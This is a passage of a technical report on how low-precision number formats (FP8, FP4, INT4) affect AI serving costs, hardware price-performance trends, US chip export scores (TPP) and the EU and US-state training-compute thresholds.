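| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | 117 billion | MXFP4 |
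| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1 trillion | INT4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | MXFP4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | MXFP4 |

OpenAI quantized its gpt-oss models mainly to reduce the memory they need. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the experts hold more than 90% of the parameters, and storing those parameters at 4.25 bits each allows the larger model to fit on one chip with 80 GB of memory. In BF16, its weights would take up 234 GB and need at least three such chips. The A100 and H100 both have 80 GB of memory and no FP4 units, so this saving doesn't depend on hardware support for FP4 arithmetic.

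Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* claims that INT4 roughly doubles generation speed. The model card limits the claim to "low-latency mode", which presumably means small batches, where memory speed is the bottleneck. The company calls the speedup lossless, but it ran all its benchmarks in INT4 and published no scores for an unquantized version.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recipe that reuses DeepSeek's FP8 training code. It rounds the expert weights to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplication. The conversion is lossless because FP8's extra exponent bits can absorb the scaling factors. For example, an FP4 value of 1.5 with a scaling factor of 4 becomes 6, which E4M3 stores exactly. DeepSeek released the base models, which had not gone through this stage, in FP8.

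DeepSeek's expert layers multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations, and the company says that existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. It estimates that future hardware could be a third more efficient. *MLIPS* (2026) ran the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash in these formats on the GB300, which has the fastest 4-bit units of the Blackwell generation, but the expert layers gained nothing from that speed. DeepSeek uses 4-bit arithmetic mainly in a small part of attention that selects which earlier tokens to consult.

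Kimi K3 also combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, according to Moonshot AI's model card. NVIDIA adds that quantization-aware training began during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pre-training. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates the model's release to 27 July 2026.

These developers have therefore saved memory but left most of the 4-bit arithmetic unused. Others convert the models afterwards to suit particular chips. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) rounds the activations of a later DeepSeek model to 4 bits, as required to use the fastest units on Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, by contrast, stores K3's experts as INT4 for a serving program that multiplies them by FP8 activations.

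### Measured costs on the same chip

SemiAnalysis' public benchmark InferenceX measures throughput and cost per token on rented-scale hardware at different speeds per user. The table uses its figures for NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, from *DeepSeek R1 · B200 · Precision Comparison* and the companion pages for Llama 3.3 70B, GLM 5/5.1, MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 and MiniMax M3.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | FP8 cost per million tokens | FP4 cost per million tokens | FP4 throughput ÷ FP8 throughput |
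|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 73 | $0.20 | $0.06 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 136 | $0.54 | $0.25 | 2.2 |
| GLM 5/5.1 | 46 | $0.35 | $0.16 | 2.1 |
| GLM 5/5.1 | 78 | $0.53 | $0.24 | 2.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 | 47 | $0.06 | $0.03 | 1.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 | 75 | $0.16 | $0.05 | 3.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 108 | $0.40 | $0.26 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | $0.12 | $0.09 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 108 | $0.20 | $0.18 | 1.1 |

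The B200 multiplies FP4 numbers twice as fast as FP8 numbers, and FP4 numbers take up about half as many bytes. A ratio above 2 is still possible when the comparison holds the speed for each user constant.

If every user of the 8-billion-parameter model needs a token every 3 milliseconds, the chip can read at most 9.9 GB between tokens. Weights in 8 bits take up 8 GB, leaving 1.9 GB for caches, enough for 7 conversations at 0.25 GB each. Weights in 4 bits leave 5.9 GB, enough for 23 conversations. Throughput rises by a factor of 3.3, even though each conversation's cache stays the same size and the chip has no 4-bit arithmetic units. This factor grows as the required speed approaches the maximum possible with 8-bit weights.

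MiniMax M2.5 fits this pattern, since its ratio rises with the speed per user, but the ratios for DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 fall. Differences in the number of chips, the software or the cache format probably explain some of the variation. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) warns that several of NVIDIA's quantized models also come with an 8-bit cache, so a comparison of weight formats may also change the cache format. On the larger GB200 NVL72 system, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · GB200 NVL72 · Precision Comparison* gives ratios of 3.1 and 6.6, and the number format is unlikely to explain all of the higher ratio.

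Another comparison keeps the number of bits the same and changes the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* tested INT4 and NVFP4 on two successors to Kimi K2 Thinking that share an architecture. Both formats store the experts in about 4 bits, but only NVFP4 can use the B200's 4-bit arithmetic units. The table gives the cost per million tokens at 40 tokens a second per user.

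| | INT4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | $0.453 | No FP4 units |
| B200 | $0.397 | $0.154 |

The new chip alone cuts the cost by a factor of 1.14, and the new chip with the new format cuts it by a factor of 2.94. If NVFP4 would cost the same as INT4 on the H200, the interaction term is 2.94 ÷ 1.14, or 2.6.

This overstates the value of the 4-bit units, because most of the NVFP4 runs used four chips and the INT4 runs used eight. Splitting a model over fewer chips reduces the communication between them. SemiAnalysis estimates that the INT4 model would also have fitted on four B200s. In the one case where both formats ran on eight chips with four simultaneous requests, NVFP4 was only 1.19 times as fast. Four requests are too few to show the benefit of faster arithmetic in decode. At eight requests per chip, NVFP4 processed 1.8 times as many tokens, but that figure includes the advantage of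 using fewer chips.

The workload also favours fast arithmetic. Each prompt had 8,192 tokens and each answer 1,024, so eight of every nine tokens went through prefill. A service with short prompts and long answers would probably gain less from the 4-bit units. SemiAnalysis did not compare the accuracy of the two formats, so the gain at equal quality could be even smaller.

### Which savings need new arithmetic units

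Older chips get the memory savings from quantization but not the arithmetic savings, and the split between the two depends on the batch size. The table shows the interaction term for the 8-billion-parameter model, comparing the original chip with the hypothetical version that has 4-bit units and the same memory. The new chip alone gives no gain, because a provider that keeps the model in 16 bits can't use the 4-bit units.

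| Requests in the batch | 4-bit weights on the original chip | 4-bit weights and arithmetic on the new chip | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4× | 4× | 1 |
| 128 | 2.4× | 4× | 1.7 |
| 512 | 1× | 4× | 4 |

With one request in the batch, the whole gain comes from the recipe, and an analyst can reasonably call it algorithmic. With 512, there is a gain only when the recipe and the chip are used together. A provider that serves chat users in small batches by day and processes documents in large batches at night could get both results from the same model and chips.

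As with 8-bit training, the algorithmic factor in FLOP is 1 in every row. With a single request, an analyst who multiplied that factor by a fixed-format hardware series would miss the whole fourfold gain. In a best-format series, the new chip's 4-bit peak is four times the old chip's 16-bit peak. An analyst who multiplied that increase by the fourfold saving in chip-hours on the original chip would get 16×, when the true gain is 4×.

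Outsiders rarely know the precision at which closed models are served, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not routinely publish it. The gpt-oss release shows that OpenAI has a working 4-bit quantization method, but the company's closed models may not use it. Testing the models from outside would not establish the format either, because good 8-bit quantization lowers scores by less than a percentage point on most tasks, and a provider could change formats as demand changes.

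Even if a provider announced a switch from 8 bits to 4, its saving would be hard to estimate. On the B200 alone, the measured throughput gain from that switch ranges from 1.1× to 3.6×. An outsider would also need to know the provider's batch sizes, its prompt lengths and the speed it promises each user.

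## Hardware price-performance trends and the choice of number format

Forecasts of AI costs usually take their hardware factor from a published trend in operations per dollar. Every such trend depends on the number format, because chips have improved far more in short formats than in FP32. From NVIDIA's A100 to its GB300, operations per dollar rose by a factor of about 1.2 in FP32 and 2.4 in 16 bits. The factor is 14 if the A100 runs in 16 bits and the GB300 in 4 bits.

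### The FP32 baseline of 2023

Epoch AI's 2023 study of hardware trends covers 47 chips used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. It has FP32 speeds for 45 of them but tensor-core FP16 speeds for only eight, too few to estimate a trend. In FP32, peak speed doubled every 2.3 years and operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or 39% a year. The operations-per-dollar trend is based on 33 chips and has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 2.9 years.

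Some of the prices are estimates. For chips that companies only rent out, such as Google's TPUs, Epoch AI took the cloud rental price and assumed that 40% of it was profit.

The study also compared formats on the same chip, and the table gives each format's speed as a multiple of the chip's FP32 speed. TF32 is a 19-bit NVIDIA format with the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16, and it lets programs written for FP32 use tensor cores.

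| Format | Average chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5× | 7× |
| FP16 on tensor cores | 8× | 15× |
| INT8 on tensor cores | 13× | 30× |

The averages exclude chips that run lower-precision formats no faster than higher-precision ones, so they describe only hardware with dedicated support for lower precision. At the FP32 rate of progress, an eightfold gain takes about seven years. A developer with a method that works in 16-bit could get the same gain on a single chip by switching from FP32.

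Epoch AI therefore warns that FP32 price-performance can rank machine-learning chips wrongly. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best FP32 price-performance in the study, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 delivered about 10 times as many operations per dollar in INT4. The example is somewhat extreme because developers use INT4 mainly for serving models. In 16-bit formats, the RTX 4090 is 2.7 times as fast as the Radeon. In FP32, it is 1.36 times as fast but has worse price-performance, so it must cost more than 1.36 times as much. Its 16-bit advantage per dollar is therefore at most about 2×.

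Epoch AI now puts the average gains over FP32 at 6× for TF32, 11× for FP16 on tensor cores and 13× for INT8. It used a different method for these figures, fitting a trend line to each format and measuring the gap between the lines. Epoch AI credits the new formats and tensor cores with about half of the overall improvement since they appeared. "Half" probably refers to a logarithmic scale, because nine years at the 2023 study's FP32 rate give a factor of 15 and switching to INT8 gives a further factor of 13.

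Epoch AI also reports a 59-fold gain from FP32 to INT8 for the H100, although the speeds in its table imply a 30-fold gain. The higher figure matches the H100's peak speed with sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the stated speed. Two analysts can therefore differ by a factor of two on the same chip and format if only one of them counts sparsity.

### Fixed formats that change

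A fixed-format series can still measure chips in different ways, because "16-bit" can refer to the speed of a chip's general-purpose units or of its tensor cores. In Epoch AI's table of chip speeds, the P100 performs 21 trillion FP16 operations a second. The H100 performs 130 trillion on its general-purpose units and 990 trillion on its tensor cores. The gain from the P100 to the H100 is therefore 6× or 47×, depending on which units the analyst picks.

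The table's FP16 column also mixes the two, listing the general-purpose speed for the H100 but the tensor-core speed, 2,200 trillion operations a second, for the newer B200. This makes the B200 look 17 times as fast as the H100, although its tensor cores are only 2.2 times as fast as the H100's. One such jump matters less in Epoch AI's overall trend for 16-bit speed, 36% a year, than in a comparison of two chips, because the trend draws on many chips.

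Chip makers can also stop prioritizing a format. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, performs 160 trillion INT8 operations a second, less than a tenth of the H100's 2,000 trillion. A series that tracks only INT8 would show hardware getting much worse in 2025. Speed in floating-point formats kept rising, so a developer with an FP8 or FP4 recipe would not have noticed the loss.

### From 30% to 49% a year

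*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) estimates this trend for leading data-centre chips. Analysts use the rate to account for cheaper hardware when adjusting token prices. According to Epoch AI's notes on the method, each chip's price is one eighth of the price of an eight-chip server, so it includes a share of the server's other parts and the links between chips. Rahman adjusts these prices with a price index for the data industry.

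When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it gave the same 30% for cost-effectiveness. It estimated that raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, and described tensor cores and shorter formats as further improvements. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), citing a 2022 Epoch AI study, reports that computing speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year. The 2023 study also found a 2.5-year doubling time for the FP32 price-performance of general graphics processors.

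Epoch AI's 2026 series grows faster, at 49% a year (uncertainty range 36% to 66%). Over ten years, 30% annual growth compounds to 14× and 49% to 54×. The two estimates differ in how they treat number formats, but also in the years they cover, the prices they use and how they combine chips.

The 2026 series covers 24 chips sold between 2023 and 2025 and weights each by how much buyers spent on it, so it tracks what buyers bought as well as what chip makers offered. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and its close relative the H200. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Falling prices also raised the price-performance of existing chips. After inflation, an H100 bought in late 2025 gave 25% more performance per dollar than an identical one bought in early 2023.

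Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the price-performance of the H100 in late 2025, but its 16-bit speed is slightly lower, so the gap comes from price. Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay and Google's at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so only NVIDIA's figures include the chip designer's profit. As Epoch AI points out, this biases the comparison in the TPU's favor.

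### Bit-operations per dollar

The 2026 series measures performance in bit-operations per second, a unit that US export rules also use:

**bit-operations per second = peak operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 that performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 15,800 trillion. In 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so it gets the same score. The table gives peak scores, in thousand trillions, for five NVIDIA chips. The 4-bit scores for the GB200 and GB300 are calculated from the ratios to BF16 speed given earlier, and the GB300's 8-bit score is based on the assumption that the chip runs FP8 at twice its 16-bit rate.

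| Chip | FP32, general-purpose units | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | – |
| A100 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| H100 | 2.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | – |
| GB200 | 2.9 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| GB300 | 2.6 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Multiplying by bit length removes the part of a speedup that is proportional to the reduction in bit length. On the A100 and the GB200, every tensor-core format in the table gets the same score, so choosing a shorter format doesn't make either chip look better.

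A chip's score in this unit still rises when its speedup exceeds the reduction in bit width. The H100's score rises 7.4-fold from FP32 to 16 bits because most of the 15-fold speedup comes from the tensor cores. The GB300's score rises by half from 16 bits to 4 because its 4-bit units run at six times the 16-bit rate, rather than the four times that would match the reduction in bit width.

Epoch AI uses the unit to compare the GB300 with the P100 of 2016. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Epoch AI doesn't list the format behind each chip's score. But the P100 scores about 0.3 in either FP32 or FP16, so the ratio of 200 implies a GB300 score of about 60, which the chip reaches only in 4 bits. With its 16-bit score of 40, the GB300 would deliver about 130 times the P100's performance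 and about 24 times its performance per dollar. For the A100, H100 and GB200, the choice among tensor-core formats makes no difference.

The factor of 37 therefore still depends on recipes. A program that had to stay in FP32 on the general-purpose units would run about 8 times as fast on the GB300 as on the P100, a gain of only 1.5× per dollar. A developer needs at least TF32 to use the tensor cores, which takes little work. They need a 4-bit recipe to reach the score that Epoch AI appears to use.

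Rahman's estimate of 30% growth a year gives a factor of about 12 over the roughly nine years between the two chips, which is half of even the 16-bit gain. His rate probably leaves out the gain from 8-bit and 4-bit formats and much of the gain from tensor cores.

A developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 on an H100 may finish a training run in two thirds of the time, but the chip's score in bit-operations stays the same. An analyst who multiplies the bit-operations series by an algorithmic factor measured in FLOP will therefore miss that time saving.

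All these series also use peak arithmetic speeds, which matter less when memory limits the work. The 2023 study found that memory bandwidth doubled only every four years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists an index from November 2026 that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so counting peak operations understated the growth in useful capacity for this kind of work.

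### Dally's thousandfold gain

Epoch AI's series remove some of the gain from shorter formats or report it separately. Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, credits all of it to hardware. In Dally's 2023 talk, the speed of a single chip for inference, the use of a trained model, rises about a thousandfold in ten years. He divides the gain into four factors:

**16 (number representation) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000**

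Complex instructions are mainly the matrix instructions that tensor cores carry out. The process factor comes from smaller transistors.

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the account to the B200 and reports a gain of 5,000× in 12 years. The factor for number representation rises to 32× with FP4, the factor for process rises to 3×, and die size adds a new factor of 2 because the B200 joins two dies of the largest size a factory can make. The five factors multiply to 4,800.

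His charts label the speeds as INT8 operations, but the number format differs between chips. The table gives the speeds in trillions of operations a second and converts the gains to bit-operations.

| Chip | Format | Speed | Gain in operations | Gain in bit-operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | FP32 | 3.94 | 1 | 1 |
| P100 (2016) | FP16 | 21.2 | 5 | 3 |
| V100 (2017) | FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 32 | 16 |
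| Q8000 (2018) | INT8, tensor cores | 261 | 66 | 17 |
| A100 (2020) | INT8 with sparsity | 1,248 | 317 | 79 |
| H100 (2022) | FP8 with sparsity | 4,000 | 1,015 | 254 |
| B200 (2024) | FP4 with sparsity | 20,000 | 5,076 | 635 |

From the V100 to the Q8000, speed doubled while bit-operations barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from the move to 8 bits. Over the whole period to the H100, correcting for bit length removes a factor of 4 from the gain. Dally attributes a factor of 16 to number representation.

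Dally explains the difference in a talk from the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). A multiplier's energy use and area grow with the square of the number of bits, so he counts each halving as a fourfold gain. His 2023 slides support this for single operations, with 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication, 1.1 for a 16-bit one and 0.2 for an 8-bit integer one. Halving the bits typically only doubles the speed of a whole chip. In the talk, Dally also describes the step from 8 bits to 4 as an almost fourfold gain, although his ledger gives it a factor of 2.

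The thousandfold total is a ratio of stated peaks, but its division into factors is an engineer's estimate. An analyst who credits formats with a factor of 4 has to assign the other factor of 4 to something else, such as the design of the matrix units, to reach the same total.

The ledger also measures speed per chip, not per dollar. Dally says NVIDIA "kind of cheated" by using two dies in the B200, and a buyer has to pay for both. He estimates that energy efficiency improved 1,250× over the 12 years, a quarter of the gain in speed.

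### The recipes behind the ledger

Most of the thousandfold gain is available only to models that stay accurate in short number formats. A model that needed FP32 on the general-purpose units would run 17 times as fast on the H100 as on the K20X. The factor rises to about 250 in 16 bits on tensor cores, about 500 in 8 bits, and 1,000 with sparsity as well. The steps to 8 bits and to sparsity use methods like those in the previous section, which keep a quantized model accurate.

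Dally's 2023 talk describes two such methods for even shorter formats. Optimal clipping chooses the largest value that a format will represent. The usual approach sets this limit at the largest value in the data, even if that value is an outlier. A lower limit makes the steps finer but cuts larger values down to the limit. For a limit *s* and *B* bits, the average squared error is

**error = (s² × 4^(−B) ÷ 3) × share of values within s + average squared excess × share of values beyond s**

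where the excess is the distance by which a value exceeds the limit. Suppose a tensor contains values up to 7, except for one in 10,000 that equals 70. In 4 bits, a limit of 70 gives an error of about 6.4. A limit of 7 gives 0.06 from rounding plus 0.40 from clipping, or 0.46, a fourteenth as much. Average error is an imperfect guide to accuracy, since a model may depend heavily on a few outliers, so developers still have to test the result.

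The other method, vector scaling, gives each group of 16 to 64 values its own scale factor. NVFP4 also scales values in small groups. NVIDIA's engineers tried vector scaling in a test chip with 4-bit arithmetic and reported negligible accuracy loss on BERT, an older language model. In one test, the circuits for the extra scale factors added 0.8% to the chip's energy use. According to Dally's 2026 talk, clipping and scaling together make NVFP4 about as accurate as a 6-bit format.

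Sparsity also requires a procedure for preparing the model. Since the A100, NVIDIA's chips have been able to skip two of every four weights, but only if those two are zero. A developer first has to prune the model by setting its least useful weights to zero, and then usually retrains it to recover the lost accuracy. NVIDIA says the technique simplifies the weights without compromising accuracy. A model that can't be pruned this way without losing accuracy doesn't benefit from the factor of 2.

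Dally lists improvements in "model efficiency" separately and puts the overall gain above 1,000×. His hardware total therefore excludes better model designs but includes gains from quantization and pruning. This makes sense for NVIDIA, whose researchers develop both the chips and these methods. But an analyst who multiplied the hardware total by the gains from quantization would count those gains twice.

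Better software also speeds up chips already in use. On the MLPerf training benchmarks, Dally's 2023 slides show new software making the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 in the A100's first results. If both figures applied to the same model, the H100 would be 2.7 times as fast as an A100 running the newer software. A hardware trend based on benchmark results would therefore include software gains that a trend based on stated peaks would not.

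### The A100 and the GB300

Comparing two chips shows how much the choice of format can change the hardware factor. Epoch AI's 2026 series gives the A100 a score per dollar of 0.65 in late 2023 and the GB300 a score of 2.33 in late 2025, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, which is a ratio of 3.58. If Epoch AI uses the GB300's 4-bit peak, the GB300 performs 12 times as many bit-operations a second as the A100, so it costs 12 ÷ 3.58, or 3.35, times as much after inflation. The table divides each gain in speed by that price ratio.

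| Measure | A100, trillion operations/s | GB300, trillion operations/s | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format: FP32, general-purpose units | 20 | 80 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Fixed format: 16-bit, tensor cores | 312 | 2,500 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed format: INT8 | 624 | 160 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Best format, training: BF16 to FP8 | 312 | 5,000 | 16 | 4.8 |
| Best format, training: BF16 to FP4 | 312 | 15,000 | 48 | 14 |
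| Best format, serving: INT8 to FP4 | 624 | 15,000 | 24 | 7.2 |
| Bit-operations | 5,000 | 60,000 | 12 | 3.6 |

The best-format rows depend on which recipes an analyst considers usable. Dally's slides for OC ACM, a local computing society, list the A100's peak as 1,248 trillion INT4 operations a second. If the A100 serves models in INT4, the gain per dollar falls from 7.2 to 3.6. Few developers could have used that peak, because models lose accuracy with 4-bit activations.

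The factor of 14 holds only if a whole training run reaches the 4-bit peak without losing quality. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe keeps about 15% of the arithmetic in BF16. The GB300 can do the rest at most six times as fast in 4-bit, so the whole run is at most 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 6), or 3.4, times as fast as a BF16 run. By the rough estimate in the section on 4-bit training, such a run retains 63% of its effective compute, which leaves a net gain of about 2.2× over BF16 on the same chip.

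Multiplying that 2.2 by the fixed 16-bit factor of 2.4 gives a total gain per dollar of about 5.2, with the 4-bit gain counted once. Using the bit-operations factor instead gives 7.7, because the extra speed of the GB300's 4-bit units is then counted in both factors. Using the best-format factor of 14 gives 31, six times the correct total.

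## How export controls and compute thresholds count low-precision operations

The United States decides which chips need an export licence partly by multiplying their operations per second by the number of bits per operation, the same unit that Epoch AI's bit-operations series uses. Laws on training large models count all operations equally, whatever their format. FP8 units that run at twice the 16-bit rate therefore don't raise a chip's export score, but a developer who trains with them reaches a legal threshold for training compute sooner.

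### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the export controls on chips. It measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, defined in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Chip makers usually count each step as two operations, so the speed on the specification sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip.

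The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. An FP8 multiplication counts as 8 bits even if the chip keeps the running sum in FP32, and multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation also counts as 8 bits. The exporter has to use the speed without sparsity; counting sparsity would double the H100's score. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter uses the one with the highest TPP.

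The table applies the formula to three NVIDIA chips. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the infrastructure company Introl, lists the H200's 16-bit speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second and its TPP as 15,832. The H100 has the same 16-bit speed. The Blackwell speeds are the rounded figures from the previous section.

| Chip | Format | Trillion operations/s | TPP in that format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 |
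| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 60,000 |

As in Epoch AI's series, halving the bits leaves the score unchanged if it exactly doubles the speed. The GB300's 4-bit units more than double the speed, which raises its score by half. If a chip ran less than twice as fast in the shorter format, that format would score lower and the exporter would use the longer one.

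Mixed formats can also raise a chip's TPP. Suppose a future chip multiplied 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations a third faster than it multiplied two 8-bit numbers. Both operations count as 8 bits, so the mixed operation would make the chip's TPP a third higher.

### Export limits in late 2026

The bureau sorts controlled chips into two main categories, 3A090.a and the less strict 3A090.b. Both use performance density as well as TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches a density of 5.92 if that area is no more than 270 square millimetres. The density test is presumably meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each fall below the main limit.

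| Rule | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Stricter category |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Less strict category |
| January 2026 rule | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review of exports from the US to China and Macau |
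| November 2026 rule | More than 12 million TPP in total | Licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide this much computing to Chinese and certain other companies |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

The January limits come from the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips above them face a presumption that the bureau will refuse a licence. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for case-by-case review, but the Blackwell chips in the table do not. Introl puts the MI325X at 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 20,800. It would exceed the 21,000 limit if its 8-bit units ran 2.02 times as fast as its 16-bit ones.

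The November rule, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the controls to computing that foreign data centres sell remotely. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the 12 million limit and lists no revision of the earlier TPP limits in its summary of the main changes. The 12 million limit covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and linked data centres count together towards it.

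By the scores above, a data centre could provide such customers with 757 H100s, 300 GB200s or 200 GB300s without exceeding the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. The GB200 and GB300 have the same 16-bit speed, so a customer who trains in BF16 gets a third less computing from 200 GB300s than from 300 GB200s. The GB300's fast 4-bit units count toward the limit even if the customer has no 4-bit recipe.

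### Thresholds for training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as notifying the European Commission and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

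None of the three laws adjusts the count for precision. In the EU, the Commission tells developers in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". California and New York also set their thresholds as plain numbers of operations, so an 8-bit operation presumably counts the same as a 16-bit one there too.

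The state laws explicitly include integer arithmetic, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. A developer who trained in INT8 might argue that its integer multiplications don't count toward the EU threshold. The Commission's reference to "all operations" makes that argument weak, although the rest of that sentence mentions only floating-point precision.

Low-precision operations also count the same as high-precision ones when a developer generates synthetic data. If a developer generates training text with a model and doesn't make the text public, the European Commission expects it to count the compute used, including compute for text it later discards. Generating 10 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters takes about 7.4 × 10²³ operations, at two per parameter per token. A 4-bit version of the model would have the same total, though it may cost much less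 to run.

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. For a dense language model, in which every token uses all the parameters, the first method is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The second uses

**C = N × L × H × U**

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s of each chip and U the utilization. The guidelines don't specify which format's peak to use for H. Either peak gives the right answer if the developer measures utilization against the same one, but combining the FP8 peak with a utilization based on the BF16 peak doubles the estimate, and the opposite mistake halves it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

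In one example, the Commission estimates that an unnamed language model took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, based on 370,000 H100-hours, a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilization of 50%. That peak is the H100's 16-bit speed, but the example doesn't mention the training format. If the model trained in FP8 and ran 1.5 times as fast as the calculation assumes, the true figure would be about 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, well outside the 30% margin.

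### One cluster in two formats

A cluster of 757 H100s is at the November export limit, with a TPP of 12 million. Suppose it reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak in BF16, and FP8 makes training 1.5 times as fast, as in the invented example at the start. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so utilization falls to 30%. For simplicity, the last row treats every operation in the FP8 run as 8-bit.

| | BF16 | FP8 |
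|---|---|---|
| TPP of the cluster | 12 million | 12 million |
| Peak FLOP/s | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Utilization | 40% | 30% |
| FLOP in 365 days | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 | 257 |
| Chip-hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.0 million | 4.7 million |
| FLOP in 365 days, weighted by bits (16-bit = 1) | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |

After a year, the BF16 run is just below the EU threshold and the FP8 run is well above it. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, reaching the threshold costs about $14 million in BF16 and $9.4 million in FP8. A cluster ten times as large would reach California and New York's 10²⁶ threshold in the same time, 386 days in BF16 or 257 days in FP8.

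The FP8 run crosses the threshold because it does more training, for example on 50% more text with the same model. Training the same model on the same text would take equal FLOP in both formats, so the legal result would be the same.

TPP leaves out most of the gain from FP8. For chips whose speed doubles when the bit length halves, it works like the fixed-format hardware series described earlier. The training thresholds count the gain as more computation, and the FP8 recipe would have an algorithmic factor of 1 if measured by their operation counts.

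An official using TPP to predict when a cluster could pass a training threshold would have to add back the speed gained from the lower-precision format. Dividing the cluster's TPP of 12 million by 16 gives its 16-bit peak in trillions of operations a second. At 40% utilization, that comes to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is too low for an FP8 run. Dividing by 8 without lowering the utilization gives 1.9 × 10²⁵, which is too high. To get the right figure, 1.4 × 10²⁵, the official would need to know how much the developer's FP8 recipe speeds up a whole run.

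### Why regulators count differently

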